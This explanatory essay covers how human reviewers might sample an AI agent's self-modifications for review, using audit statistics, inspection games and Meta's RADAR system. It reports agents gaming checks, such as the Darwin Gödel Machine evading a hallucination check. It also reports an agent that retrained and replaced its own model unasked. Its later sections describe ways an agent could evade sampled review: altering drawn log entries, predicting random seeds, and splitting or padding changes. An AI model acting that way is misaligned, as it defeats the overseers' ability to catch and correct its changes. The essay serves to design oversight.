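# Choosing which of an AI agent's changes to itself a human should review

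## What do agents change about themselves, and why can people not read it all?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. That software, the harness, gives the model tools, instructions and a memory that outlasts a single conversation. Much of an agent's ability to do a job comes from the harness rather than from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of a harness is prose or program code, which language models write well, so an agent can edit its own harness. A self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own memory, instructions, skills, tools, code or weights. Correcting a mistake in an answer doesn't count as one unless the agent also writes down the lesson and follows it later.

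Some of these changes are bad, meaning that a careful, well-informed reviewer would reject them. A bad change might break something that worked, drop a safeguard, or raise a test score by a trick. Reviewers could catch many bad changes by reading every change, but agents now write changes much faster than people can read them, so somebody has to choose which ones a person reviews.

### What can change

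*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is everything around them: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. For a reviewer, this is the most important division, because a person can read Σ but not θ. Some kinds of change to Σ take much more effort to check than others.

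Memories are the simplest thing an agent changes about itself. Suppose a coding agent loses an hour because its tests need a database that was not running. It adds a line to its memory file saying to start the database first, and does so from then on. *从Agent进化到个人成长* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), distinguishes fixing the current task, which leaves no trace, from writing a failure into long-term memory, which puts a standing constraint on what the agent does by default. Anyone can read or delete such a line in seconds, but deleting it does not undo the work the agent did while the line was there. A note that is sensible in one project ("skip the slow tests") may also be harmful in the next.

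A written rule has a wider effect than a memory, because it applies to every task and not only when the agent looks it up. An agent might add a sentence to its standing instructions that requires a security scan before it submits code, or it might delete that sentence. Restoring the old instructions is easy as long as someone has kept them, so 虎嗅网 lists version control and a way to roll back among the things that anyone who allows deep self-modification has to provide.

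Skills are longer documents that explain how to do a particular kind of work, and tools are small programs that the agent can call, such as a script that cleans up a spreadsheet. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite skills written by experts, with no task to try them on and no feedback. Every model did worse with the rewritten skills on every benchmark, and after thirty rounds the average loss on one of them, SkillsBench, was 15 percentage points. The rewriting made each document more like what the model would have written on its own, and expert knowledge outside that range was lost first. When the researchers put this knowledge back, much of the lost performance returned. A reviewer who read only the latest version might well find nothing wrong, since the damage lies in what is missing. They would need to compare it with the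 earlier version and know the subject well enough to notice which omissions matter.

Harness code is the program that runs the agent. It controls when the agent calls a tool, how it recovers from an error, and when it stops. An agent might rewrite the routine that retries a failed command, for example. A programmer can read the edit line by line, but this is slow. Ren and colleagues also caution that inspecting the code does not show how well the agent will perform after the edit. An edit is simple to revert at first, but reverting it gets harder once later edits build on it.

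Changes to a model's weights are the hardest to read. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, describes systems in which a model sets itself problems, or writes its own study notes, and then trains on the result. In one of them, R-Zero, the answers the model supplied for its own training got worse. Nobody can read the difference between two sets of weights and say what the model has learned. People can only test how it behaves in the situations they think of. Undoing the change means restoring a saved copy of the old model, if there is one, and losing any improvements from the training along with the faults.

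### Propose, test, keep or discard

Most self-modification in research systems runs in a loop. The agent proposes a change, a test measures the changed version, and the change is kept or discarded based on the result. This loop relaxes a much stricter idea from 2003, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will be useful. As 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 points out, that condition is almost impossible to meet in real engineering, so researchers settled for testing the new version.

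The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, is the best-known result of that compromise. It keeps an archive of agents and picks a parent from it, guided by scores on a programming benchmark. The parent rewrites its own source code to produce a child. The system then tests the child on the benchmark and, if the child works, adds it to the archive as a possible parent. The underlying language model stays the same, so only the harness changes.

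The system in *Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026), from autumn 2026, adds a forecast to the loop before the resource-intensive test. A separate component predicts how well the changed agent will do on each task, and the agent can revise its proposal in response. After the test, the system uses the real outcome to improve the forecaster. It outperformed HyperAgents, the system it builds on, in all four areas tested, which ranged from multilingual coding to grading olympiad mathematics, with average performance up to 46% higher over the generations. The agent can change how it solves tasks, how it proposes changes and how it predicts their effects, so a reviewer has to consider edits to how the agent chooses changes as well as edits to how it solves tasks.

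There is good reason to doubt that the test in the middle of the loop is reliable. If it were, people would have little need to read any of the changes. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Kan Ren, 2026) examined seven methods of this kind on six models, with more than ten million model calls. It found that some proposed changes were helpful, but that selecting by score was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones. The errors accumulated from round to round. The usual margin between two competing methods, a few percentage points, was smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method.

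ELITE, a system from Ren and colleagues, does not test whether its edits improve performance. It writes several alternative edits, compares the code, merges the parts that seem compatible, and checks only that the new version is valid and runs. On sixty tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, it went from 60.0% to 85.6%, against 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a gap of less than one task. The expensive performance test may therefore have contributed little. The basic checks did matter, since performance collapsed when the researchers removed them, but they don't establish that a change is good. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that changes to the harness can raise benchmark scores, but that the gains are unreliable and carry over inconsistently to other settings.

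Some bad changes also pass their test, even though a careful reviewer who understood them would reject them. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the Darwin Gödel Machine got around a check meant to detect made-up output. The same article reports false speed-ups from AIDE², a July 2026 system in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, names the quality of feedback and independent validation among the field's central constraints. Human review is one source of independent validation, but it is scarce.

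### How many changes there are

People use "self-improvement" for two different situations. In the first, an agent edits itself live, changing a rule and working under the new one minutes later, with no release in between and perhaps no record except the file itself. In the second, a company has its model write the next version of the company's own product. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, meant something like the second when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and enhance their successors. A change to a company's shared code normally has a date and an author, goes through automatic checks, and waits for a release, while a live edit may have none of these.

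The figures below come from companies. They show how fast models can write changes and how far human reading lags behind, but they do not count the changes that live agents make to themselves.

In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, merged about 2,500 code changes a day into its main repository. Anthropic (2026) reported in an account of its new source-control system that the number was over 30,000 as of September. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart in more detail: around 1,000 changes per weekday in January, about 17,000 in early September, and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. So 30,000 appears to be closer to a peak than to the month's average. At five minutes per change, reading 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 people.

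Some of that code is part of an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, has its own repository, and Claude writes about 90% of its code, according to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, so the model writes most of the software it runs inside. Wang reports that line-by-line review by people is "incredibly difficult if not impossible" at this pace, and that the team has handed most of the reading to machines and reserves human attention for riskier changes.

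Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and finds that humans remain involved even as AI automates parts of the work. But an engineer can contribute to a change without reading much of it, for example by describing what is wanted, glancing at the result and accepting it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether oversight can keep pace as AI research speeds up, and they propose metrics that companies could track to find out.

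### Changes that never reach the list

Any scheme for choosing changes needs a list to choose from. Auditors and survey statisticians call the complete list the sampling frame, and for a company's code it is roughly the repository's log. For an agent that edits itself live, the list may be incomplete. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application it was maintaining and future copies of itself. Nobody had told it to train, modify or replace a model.

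A reviewer who picks changes from the code log could miss a replacement like that, because no selection method can pick a change that isn't in the log. Reviewers first need a record of everything the agent can alter, kept by something other than the agent.

### Three ways to choose, and a running example

There are three main ways to pick changes from a list. Random sampling gives every change the same selection probability, or chance of going to a reviewer. Risk-weighted sampling gives a higher selection probability to changes with a higher predicted likelihood or severity of harm. Anomaly-triggered review sends a change to a reviewer when the change or its measured effect is unusual.

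A single example lets us compare them. An agent makes 2,000 changes to itself in a week, all of them on the list, and 20 are bad. The base rate, or share of all changes that are bad, is 1%. People can read 100 changes a week with care, and this is the review budget. One reviewer working forty hours would have 24 minutes per change. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the example includes a catch rate of 80%, which means they recognise four in five of the bad changes they are shown.

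All of these numbers are invented and rounded to keep the arithmetic simple, and the 1% is not an estimate of how often real agents go wrong. The example also treats the 20 bad changes as equally harmful, which real ones would not be. It counts a clumsy memory about a database the same as a deleted security rule.

The review budget covers 100 changes, which is 5% of the week's total. Only 20 of the week's changes are bad, so perfect selection would put all of them in front of the reviewers, who would recognise 16 on average. Raising that average would require more accurate reviewers.

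## What does reviewing changes at random achieve?

Random sampling is the simplest of the three methods. Reviewers read 100 of the week's 2,000 changes, chosen at random. That is 5% of the changes, so on average the sample includes one of the 20 bad ones. Reviewers recognise 80% of the bad changes they read, so they catch an average of 0.8 a week, compared with 16 under perfect selection, where they would read all 20.

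Reviewing a random sample of changes lets people estimate how many bad changes there are among those nobody read, which is hard to do from changes picked because they looked suspicious. The prospect of review might also deter an agent from making some bad changes, as the prospect of an audit deters some people from cheating on their taxes. Another method would be better if the only goal were to find bad changes. The case for estimation is mathematical and solid, but the case for deterrence rests on experiments with people, and it is much less clear that it applies to agents.

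### Measuring the base rate

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment, and an auditor wants to know how often staff skipped this step in a year with 100,000 payments. The auditor draws a few dozen payments and notes whether each one has an approval. This is called attribute sampling because the auditor records only whether each item has a certain attribute, not how much money is involved. Reviewing an agent's changes works the same way if each review ends in a yes or a no.

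The PCAOB regulates the auditors of listed companies in the US. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, has auditors consider three quantities when choosing a sample size. The tolerable rate is the highest rate of deviations from the rule that the auditor could accept without changing the rest of the audit. The expected rate is the auditor's estimate of the true rate before sampling. The allowable risk is the chance the auditor will accept of drawing a reassuring sample from a population whose true rate is worse than tolerable. This risk is often set at 5% or 10%, which people also describe as 95% or 90% confidence. The sample needs to be larger if the tolerable rate is lower, the expected rate is higher or the allowable risk is lower.

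In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5%. If the auditor examines 60 items and finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, that risk may be too high. McGraw Hill reprints the tables with the figures behind this example, which come from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. At a 5% risk, finding no deviations in 60 items gives an upper limit of 4.9% for the true rate, just below the tolerable rate. One deviation raises the limit to 7.7%, and two raise it to 10.2%.

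These limits come from a short calculation. If a share p of the changes is bad, n changes drawn at random are all good with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 3%, a sample of 100 would be all good about 5% of the time, and less often if p were higher. The limit for a sample of n is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the limit is about 3/n.

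This is the rule of three. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) derives it for election audits. The auditor examines enough items to expect three bad ones if bad items occur at the rate they are worried about. For 99% confidence, the expected number rises from three to about five (4.6, strictly).

In the running example, 100 reviews that find nothing bad are still consistent with a base rate as high as about 3%, or some 60 bad changes in the week, which is three times the true number. That limit assumes that reviewers catch every bad change they see. If they catch only 80%, the chance that a randomly chosen change is rejected is 0.8p instead of p, where p is the base rate, and the limit rises to about 3.7%, or some 74 bad changes. The PCAOB calls this sort of error nonsampling risk, and its standard states that proper planning and supervision can make it negligible.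 That seems optimistic for an agent's changes, since even a careful reader can miss an omission like those in Chen's rewritten skills.

With 20 bad changes on the list, reviewers would recognise none of them in about 44% of weeks. If they recognise one, their best estimate of the base rate is 1%, or 1.25% after allowing for the catch rate. But the upper limit is 4.7%, or 94 bad changes, even before allowing for the catch rate. So reviewers can use a single week's sample to rule out an agent that gets one change in ten wrong, but they can't use it to distinguish an agent with 20 bad changes a week from one with 60.

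Reviewers can get a more precise estimate by pooling several weeks. After four weeks they would have read 400 changes and recognised about three bad ones, and the table's upper limit for three in 400 is 2.0%. But the pooled figure is an average over the month, and an agent that changes how it proposes changes may have a different base rate in the fourth week than in the first. The average can hide a week with many bad changes, and the longer reviewers spend collecting data, the more out of date the estimate becomes.

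#### Why the length of the list hardly matters

The rule of three uses the number of changes people read but not the number the agent made. Rivest compares this to taking a handful of well-mixed sand with some black grains, which is as likely to include a black grain whether it comes from a cup, a bucket or a beach. The PCAOB likewise says the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small. If people read 100 changes from a list of 2,000, an exact calculation lowers the limit from 60 bad changes to 57, because 100 is a noticeable part of the list. For a list of 30,000, about as many changes as Anthropic merged on its busiest day, the limit would be almost exactly 3%.

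This is convenient for anyone overseeing a fast agent, since they can estimate its rate of bad changes just as precisely without reading more as it speeds up. But if that rate stays the same, the number of bad changes grows as the agent makes more changes. At a rate of 3%, 30,000 changes include 900 bad ones.

#### Why auditors get by with small samples

A sample of 100 reviews is large by the standards of financial auditing. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts of six large accounting firms. For tests of this kind, the firms typically planned for 90–95% confidence, no expected deviations and a tolerable deviation rate of 5–10%, which gives samples of 22 to 59 items.

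In the running example, a tolerable rate of 5% would allow 100 bad changes a week, which few people would accept from an agent that edits itself. Auditors can accept that rate partly because a payment made without approval is usually still correct, so errors in the accounts are rarer than deviations from the rule. That reason doesn't apply to bad changes, which are by definition changes that a careful reviewer would reject.

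Auditors also rely on other tests. The PCAOB's standard includes a simple model that calculates the risk of missing a serious error by multiplying the chance that the error arises, the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and the chance that each of the auditor's tests misses it. If the controls miss half of such errors and the auditor's other checks miss 30% of the rest, a final test can miss a third of those that remain and still keep the overall risk at 5%. An agent's automatic tests might similarly let reviewers check fewer changes. But the multiplication works only if the checks fail independently, and a change written to get past an automatic test may well look good to a person too. Test scores also had a poor record in Kan Ren's experiments, which suggests that the reduction in reviewing should be small.

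### Finding bad changes

A reviewer who wants to find at least one bad change, and doesn't need to estimate how many there are, can use discovery sampling. If a share v of all changes is bad, n random draws include at least one bad change with probability 1 − (1 − v)^n. The rule of three uses the same calculation, but to put an upper limit on v rather than to choose n. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, a guide from the US food safety inspectorate (FSIS), lists the sample sizes needed. When 1% of items are in violation, an inspector needs 230 samples for a 90% chance of finding at least one, 300 for 95% and 460 for 99%.

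With v at 1% and n at 100, the formula gives 63%. It assumes that each change goes back into the pile after it is drawn, but reviewers don't read the same change twice. Each good change they remove makes the bad ones a slightly larger share of what is left. The chance of missing is 1,980/2,000 on the first draw, 1,979/1,999 on the second if the first missed, and so on for 100 draws. For a list of N changes with D bad ones, the chance of including at least one bad change is 1 − C(N − D, n)/C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. This gives 64% in the running example. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses this version to plan searches for contaminated patches in a building.

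PNNL's method assumes that a test never misses contamination. Reviewers do miss bad changes, and if they recognise 80% of the ones they review, the chance that they catch at least one of the week's bad changes falls to 56%. How well random sampling works depends heavily on how many bad changes there are.

| Bad changes among 2,000 | Chance that 100 random reviews include at least one | Chance that reviewers recognise at least one |
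|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | 56% |
| 60 | 96% | 92% |

To raise the chance of reviewing at least one of the 20 bad changes to 95%, people would have to read about 280 changes a week, nearly three times the review budget. Most of the other 19 would still go through.

Finding one bad change can help reviewers find others. PCAOB has auditors consider the cause of each deviation and whether it was deliberate, since a deliberate one calls for a wider investigation. In Christensen and colleagues' survey, two firms allowed auditors who found a deviation to double the sample and carry on. An expert at another firm said it usually doesn't do this, because auditors would probably just find more deviations, and that it more commonly changes the rest of the audit. Similarly, a reviewer who finds an agent's memory with an instruction to skip the security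 scan can search for every other place where that instruction appears. This helps when bad changes have a common cause, but not when a bad change is the only one of its kind.

#### Rare disasters

Suppose 19 of the 20 bad changes are minor and one is a disaster, such as an edit that gives anyone on the internet access to the company's customer records. The chance that a random sample includes any particular change is n/N, which here is 5%. After accounting for the catch rate, the chance that a reviewer catches the disaster is 4%. Drawing the same number of changes in a different way doesn't improve these odds as long as every change is equally likely to be picked. To raise the chance of inclusion to 95%, people would have to read 1,900 of the 2,000 changes.

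Rivest makes a related point about election laws that require officials to check a fixed percentage of the results. By the rule of three, checking 1% gives 95% confidence of finding at least one corrupted item only if there are at least 300 of them. In the running example, reviewing 5% of changes gives the same confidence only if at least 60 are bad, by which point things have already gone badly wrong.

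If the agent made one disastrous change every week, reviewers would have an 88% chance of recognising at least one within a year. Over that year, the agent would make 52 such changes and reviewers would recognise about two. By sampling at random, reviewers can therefore eventually learn that an agent regularly does something terrible, but that is too late when a single occurrence is unacceptable. Random sampling is also a slow way to show that disasters are rare. To establish with 95% confidence that they make up less than one change in 2,000, reviewers would need about 6,000 reviews that find no disasters, which would take 60 weeks of the review budget.

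### Deterring bad changes

The discussion so far has assumed that review doesn't affect how many bad changes are made. But someone who knows that a reviewer may check their work might behave differently. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector who can't check everything faces someone who might gain by breaking a rule.

Suppose that breaking the rule brings a gain g if nobody detects it and a loss L if somebody does, and that obeying brings nothing either way. If the probability of detection is q, breaking the rule is worth (1 − q)g − qL on average. This is negative when qL is larger than (1 − q)g, which rearranges to

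q > g/(g + L).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for states that have signed an arms-control treaty and might secretly violate it. A low chance of detection can be enough to deter a violation if the loss from being caught is large. In the running example, a bad change has a 5% chance of being reviewed and, if reviewed, an 80% chance of being recognized as bad, so q is 4%. The loss must then be more than 24 times the gain.

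Avenhaus's everyday example is ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. Travelling without a ticket stops being worthwhile financially when the chance of inspection exceeds the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, the threshold is 5%. According to Avenhaus, the real numbers in Munich roughly fitted the model, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them, so an inspection rate that was about right on average could still miss the people it was meant to catch.

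The inspector also has to keep inspecting. If everybody obeys, inspections seem like a waste of money, but cutting back makes breaking the rule profitable again. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, describes a solution in which the inspector announces a strategy in advance and commits to it. For people reviewing an agent, this would mean setting a sampling rate and not lowering it after a few weeks without finding problems.

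#### What happens when people expect an audit

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports the best-known field experiment on audits and corruption. It took place in 2003 and 2004 in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money. Before construction began, randomly chosen villages learned that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project, instead of the usual chance of about 4%. To measure theft, engineers later dug holes in the finished roads to see how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. The researchers compared what each road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

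In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit for certain. Estimates of the reduction varied somewhat with the method, and Olken puts it at about eight percentage points. The threat of an audit, rather than any correction by the auditors, seems to have reduced the missing spending, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages they visited only after the engineers had taken their measurements.

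A surprising amount of money was still missing when q appeared to be 100%, but an audit does not guarantee that a theft will be detected and punished. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but most of their findings were about procedure, such as missing receipts, and would not have supported a prosecution. The audits had a larger effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. The auditors did not look at who got the jobs, so Olken suggests that some of the corruption may have moved to where nobody was checking.

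Tax authorities have run larger experiments, including one in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011). The authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Announcing a high chance of an audit brought in substantial extra revenue. However, according to NBER's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), Denmark's overall rate of evasion is low mainly because employers and others report income independently, which makes cheating difficult. The equivalent for an agent would be a record of its changes written by another system.

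Neither experiment tests whether people weigh the odds as the formula assumes. Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tried to test this with 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay. The tax authority sent a letter to every firm in the main comparison, and some of the letters included the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty. Firms given these figures paid about 7% more tax over the following year than firms that got the plain letter, though the effect roughly halved in the second year and was no longer statistically significant.

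The researchers also randomly varied the figures, so one firm might read that its audit probability was 8% and a similar firm that it was 15%. This made no measurable difference to what they paid. In a separate group, it also made no difference whether the letter gave a 25% or a 50% chance of an audit. A survey found that the letters had on average lowered the firms' estimate of how likely an audit was, yet the firms paid more. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the mention of an audit frightened people into paying and that they largely ignored the probability.

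These experiments are good evidence that a credible threat of inspection changes what people do, but much weaker evidence for the formula. In Uruguay the sampling rate that people were told about didn't matter, and in Indonesia most of the theft continued even at a rate of 100%.

#### Does any of this apply to an agent?

The formula can also be applied to an AI agent. An agent might gain from a bad change by scoring higher on the test that decides which changes it keeps, and a reviewer might detect the change. But when reviewers reject a change, they normally just restore the previous version. This leaves the agent where it would have been without the change, so L is zero and the condition becomes q > 1, which no amount of sampling can satisfy. An agent optimizing only for a higher score would do best to try every trick available and let the reviewers remove the few they found.

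People would have to add a further consequence. They could, for example, suspend the agent's permission to edit itself, go back to a much older version, or count the rejection heavily against it in training. They would also need reason to think the agent responds to the consequence. An agent that reads about the policy in its instructions might take it into account when it plans, as a taxpayer does. Training could produce a similar result without the agent planning anything. If developers reward and penalise the agent according to the outcomes of random reviews, bad changes receive an average reward of (1 − q)g − qL, and training favours whatever receives more. But reviewers in the running example recognise fewer than one bad change a week, which is very little to train on. If the model's weights stay fixed and nothing about past reviews reaches its instructions or memory, the penalties can't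 affect its behaviour.

Even an agent that responds perfectly to penalties will make mistakes. Avenhaus mentions passengers who own a monthly ticket but have left it at home, and many of an agent's bad changes are probably more like this than like fare dodging. The agent that writes down "skip the slow tests" may not have known this would be harmful in the next project. A penalty can't deter an agent from a mistake it doesn't know it is making, though it could make the agent check its work more thoroughly.

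The Uruguayan result makes it even harder to guess what an agent would do. If audits work on people mainly through fear, evidence from people is a poor guide to a system that may not feel any. A sentence about random reviews in an agent's instructions might have a large effect or none. People could find out by comparing agents with and without the sentence, but to have an 80% chance of noticing that the base rate had halved from 1% to 0.5%, they would need to review about 4,700 changes in each group. On the review budget, that would take 94 weeks in total, even if the reviewers never missed anything.

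A safety plan shouldn't rely on my reading of this evidence, so I would treat deterrence as a possible bonus.

### What a valid draw needs

The estimates above depend on every change having the same chance of selection, and deterrence depends on the agent being unable to tell which changes people will read. Neither condition is guaranteed when the agent can write to files and run programs.

The log of changes from which reviewers draw their sample has to be complete, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Under PCAOB's standard, an auditor who suspects that a company has left some sales out of its books should start from another source, such as the shipping documents, and check whether each shipment appears as a sale. People can check an agent's log in a similar way by saving a copy of its instructions, memory, tools, code and weights at the start and end of the week, and looking for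 differences that no log entry explains. This comparison would have exposed the model replacement in Irregular's experiments.

The log also has to be closed before anyone draws from it. In Rivest's model of an election audit, the adversary has finished tampering by the time the auditors choose what to check. If an agent can still alter an entry after learning that reviewers have drawn it, it can make that entry look acceptable and leave the rest alone. The draw should also cover the whole week, since reviewers who draw on Thursday can't select Friday's changes. Sometimes reviewers will draw a change they can't examine, perhaps because the earlier version is gone. The PCAOB ordinarily has auditors count such an item as a deviation. This rule is sensible for an agent too, because otherwise the agent could pass review by losing the records.

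A computer usually produces random numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number, the seed, so anyone who knows both can work out in advance which changes will be picked. An agent with access to the repository that holds the review script may know both. Reviewers can avoid this by choosing the seed after the log closes, on a machine the agent can't reach, or by rolling dice. They shouldn't scroll through the list and pick changes that seem random to them. Auditors call this haphazard selection, and five of the firms in Christensen and colleagues' survey allowed it, although there is some evidence that auditors struggle to pick unbiased samples this way. An agent with a record of past reviews might also learn which sorts of change its reviewers tend to skip.

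People, not the agent, also need to decide what counts as one change. With a fixed budget of 100 reviews, an agent can cut each bad change's chance of review from 5% to 2.5% by splitting its harmless edits so that the list grows from 2,000 entries to 4,000. The loss needed to deter a bad change then rises from 24 times the gain to 49 times. An agent could also put one bad edit in the middle of a very long change, where a reviewer with 24 minutes is less likely to notice it.

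## Does ranking changes by risk find more of the bad ones?

A random draw is as likely to pick a note about a database as an edit that turns off a security scan. Most people who could review only 100 changes would rather review the security edit. Auditors face the same problem with invoices of very different sizes, and many make an item's chance of selection depend on how much money it involves. Software teams at Meta and Anthropic now do something similar with code changes, using predictions of which ones are likely to cause trouble.

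Meta's figures suggest that reviewers could find several times as many bad changes by using a good prediction of risk as by picking the same number of changes at random. But Meta's model predicts a kind of failure that the company already records, and many of the ways an agent could damage itself would leave no such record.

### How auditors sample by value

In monetary unit sampling, the auditor draws dollars at random instead of invoices. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide for accountants, compares each dollar to a hook that pulls in the whole invoice containing it. An $800 invoice has eight times as many hooks as a $100 one, so it is eight times as likely to be selected. Kenneth Stringer developed the method at an accounting firm with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan and presented it in 1963, according to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a chapter from the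 US National Research Council.

Suppose five invoices add up to $2,000 and the auditor has time to examine two. The auditor lines them up so that the first covers dollars 1 to 300, the second dollars 301 to 1,100, and so on. Dividing $2,000 by two gives an interval of $1,000. The auditor picks a random starting dollar within the first interval, say dollar 450, and examines the invoices that contain dollar 450 and dollar 1,450. The table uses the invoices and errors from a made-up example in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*.

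| Invoice | Error in it | Chance of selection by value | Chance if the auditor draws two at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $30 | 30% | 40% |
| $800 | $40 | 80% | 40% |
| $600 | $60 | 60% | 40% |
| $200 | $50 | 20% | 40% |
| $100 | $100 | 10% | 40% |

Sampling by value does slightly worse here. It finds $97 of the $280 in errors on average, and a plain random draw finds $112, because the largest error is in the smallest invoice. The method finds more only if errors tend to go with value. In real accounts they do, though not strongly. Across 55 sets of customer debts, the median error rate was 2.4% when researchers counted items and 4.0% when they counted dollars. For 26 inventories it was 15.4% and 18.6%. (The researchers had picked accounts with many errors, so the rates themselves are not typical.)

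A better reason for auditors to favour large invoices is that an invoice can't be overstated by more than its value, so skipping a $100 invoice misses at most a $100 overstatement. No visible feature of a change to an agent limits the harm it can do, and deleting one line can do more harm than rewriting a thousand.

### What takes the place of money

Expected harm, the chance that a change does harm multiplied by how much harm it would do, is the natural substitute for an invoice's value. Suppose a new memory has a 20% chance of wasting an hour of somebody's time, and an edit that drops a security scan has a 2% chance of causing a breach that takes 1,000 hours to clean up. The memory's expected harm is 0.2 hours and the edit's is 20 hours. If the week's 2,000 changes have a total expected harm of 1,000 hours, dividing that total by 100 reviews gives an interval of 10 hours. The edit's expected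 harm is larger than the interval, so a reviewer is certain to see it. The memory has a 2% chance of review, compared with 5% under random sampling.

The memory is also ten times as likely as the edit to cause a problem, so a reviewer who wanted to find as many bad changes as possible would rank the memory above the edit instead. Ranking by expected harm can find fewer bad changes than ranking by the probability of a problem alone and still prevent more damage.

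An auditor can read the value off an invoice, but people have to estimate a change's expected harm from features they can observe. Two published systems show some of the features that companies use. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, and Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a product that decides how many people have to approve a code change. Other features have only been proposed so far.

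| Feature | Example of a higher-risk change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the change touches | An edit to permissions, safeguards or tests | In use at Meta and Anthropic, with results only for whole systems |
| How far its effects reach | A standing instruction that applies to every task | Proposed |
| Whether people can undo it | A new model with no saved copy of the old one | Proposed |
| The record of similar changes | A kind of change that reviewers have often rejected | Tested on ordinary software, and in use at Meta |

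The record of similar changes has the most research behind it. Adams and colleagues cite studies from as early as 2000 in which a program's history predicted which parts would contain faults, and later studies that made such predictions for individual changes. None of these studies involved an agent changing itself.

Engineers call the reach of a change its blast radius, which depends on both what the code does and who uses it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani, an engineer who also helped write Anthropic's account of reviewing Claude Code, points out that a solo developer with no users has a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. Similarly, an agent's edit to its own retry routine might matter far more when a thousand copies of the agent are running than in a test environment.

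### Meta's RADAR

Engineers at Meta call a code change a diff and say it lands when it enters the shared codebase. Over one year, the number of diffs per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) so that low-risk diffs could land without waiting for a person. A diff that fails any stage of the system goes to a human reviewer.

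One of the sources that feed RADAR is RACER, an AI agent that carries out routine jobs such as removing code that nothing uses. Each job has a runbook, which is a prepared prompt with the instructions for that type of change. A diff from RACER passes through the following stages:

1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the diff. Changes from an ordinary script that always does the same thing can skip the later AI review, because people have already vetted the script. Changes from an AI model can't, because each one may be different.
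2. RADAR checks the runbook's record over the previous 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents, which are failures in Meta's live services. It must also have few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough landed diffs for the record to mean something. Each runbook has a daily limit as well, from 10 diffs up to 2,000.
3. Fixed rules exclude some diffs whatever their record, including those that touch open-source code or code covered by US financial reporting law.
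4. The Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model, estimates how likely the diff is to cause a bad outcome, mainly a production incident. RADAR's threshold is a percentile. For most AI sources only the safest 20% of diffs qualify, and for runbooks with a strong record the safest 50% do.
5. A language model reads the diff. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or added logging, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk sends the diff to a person.
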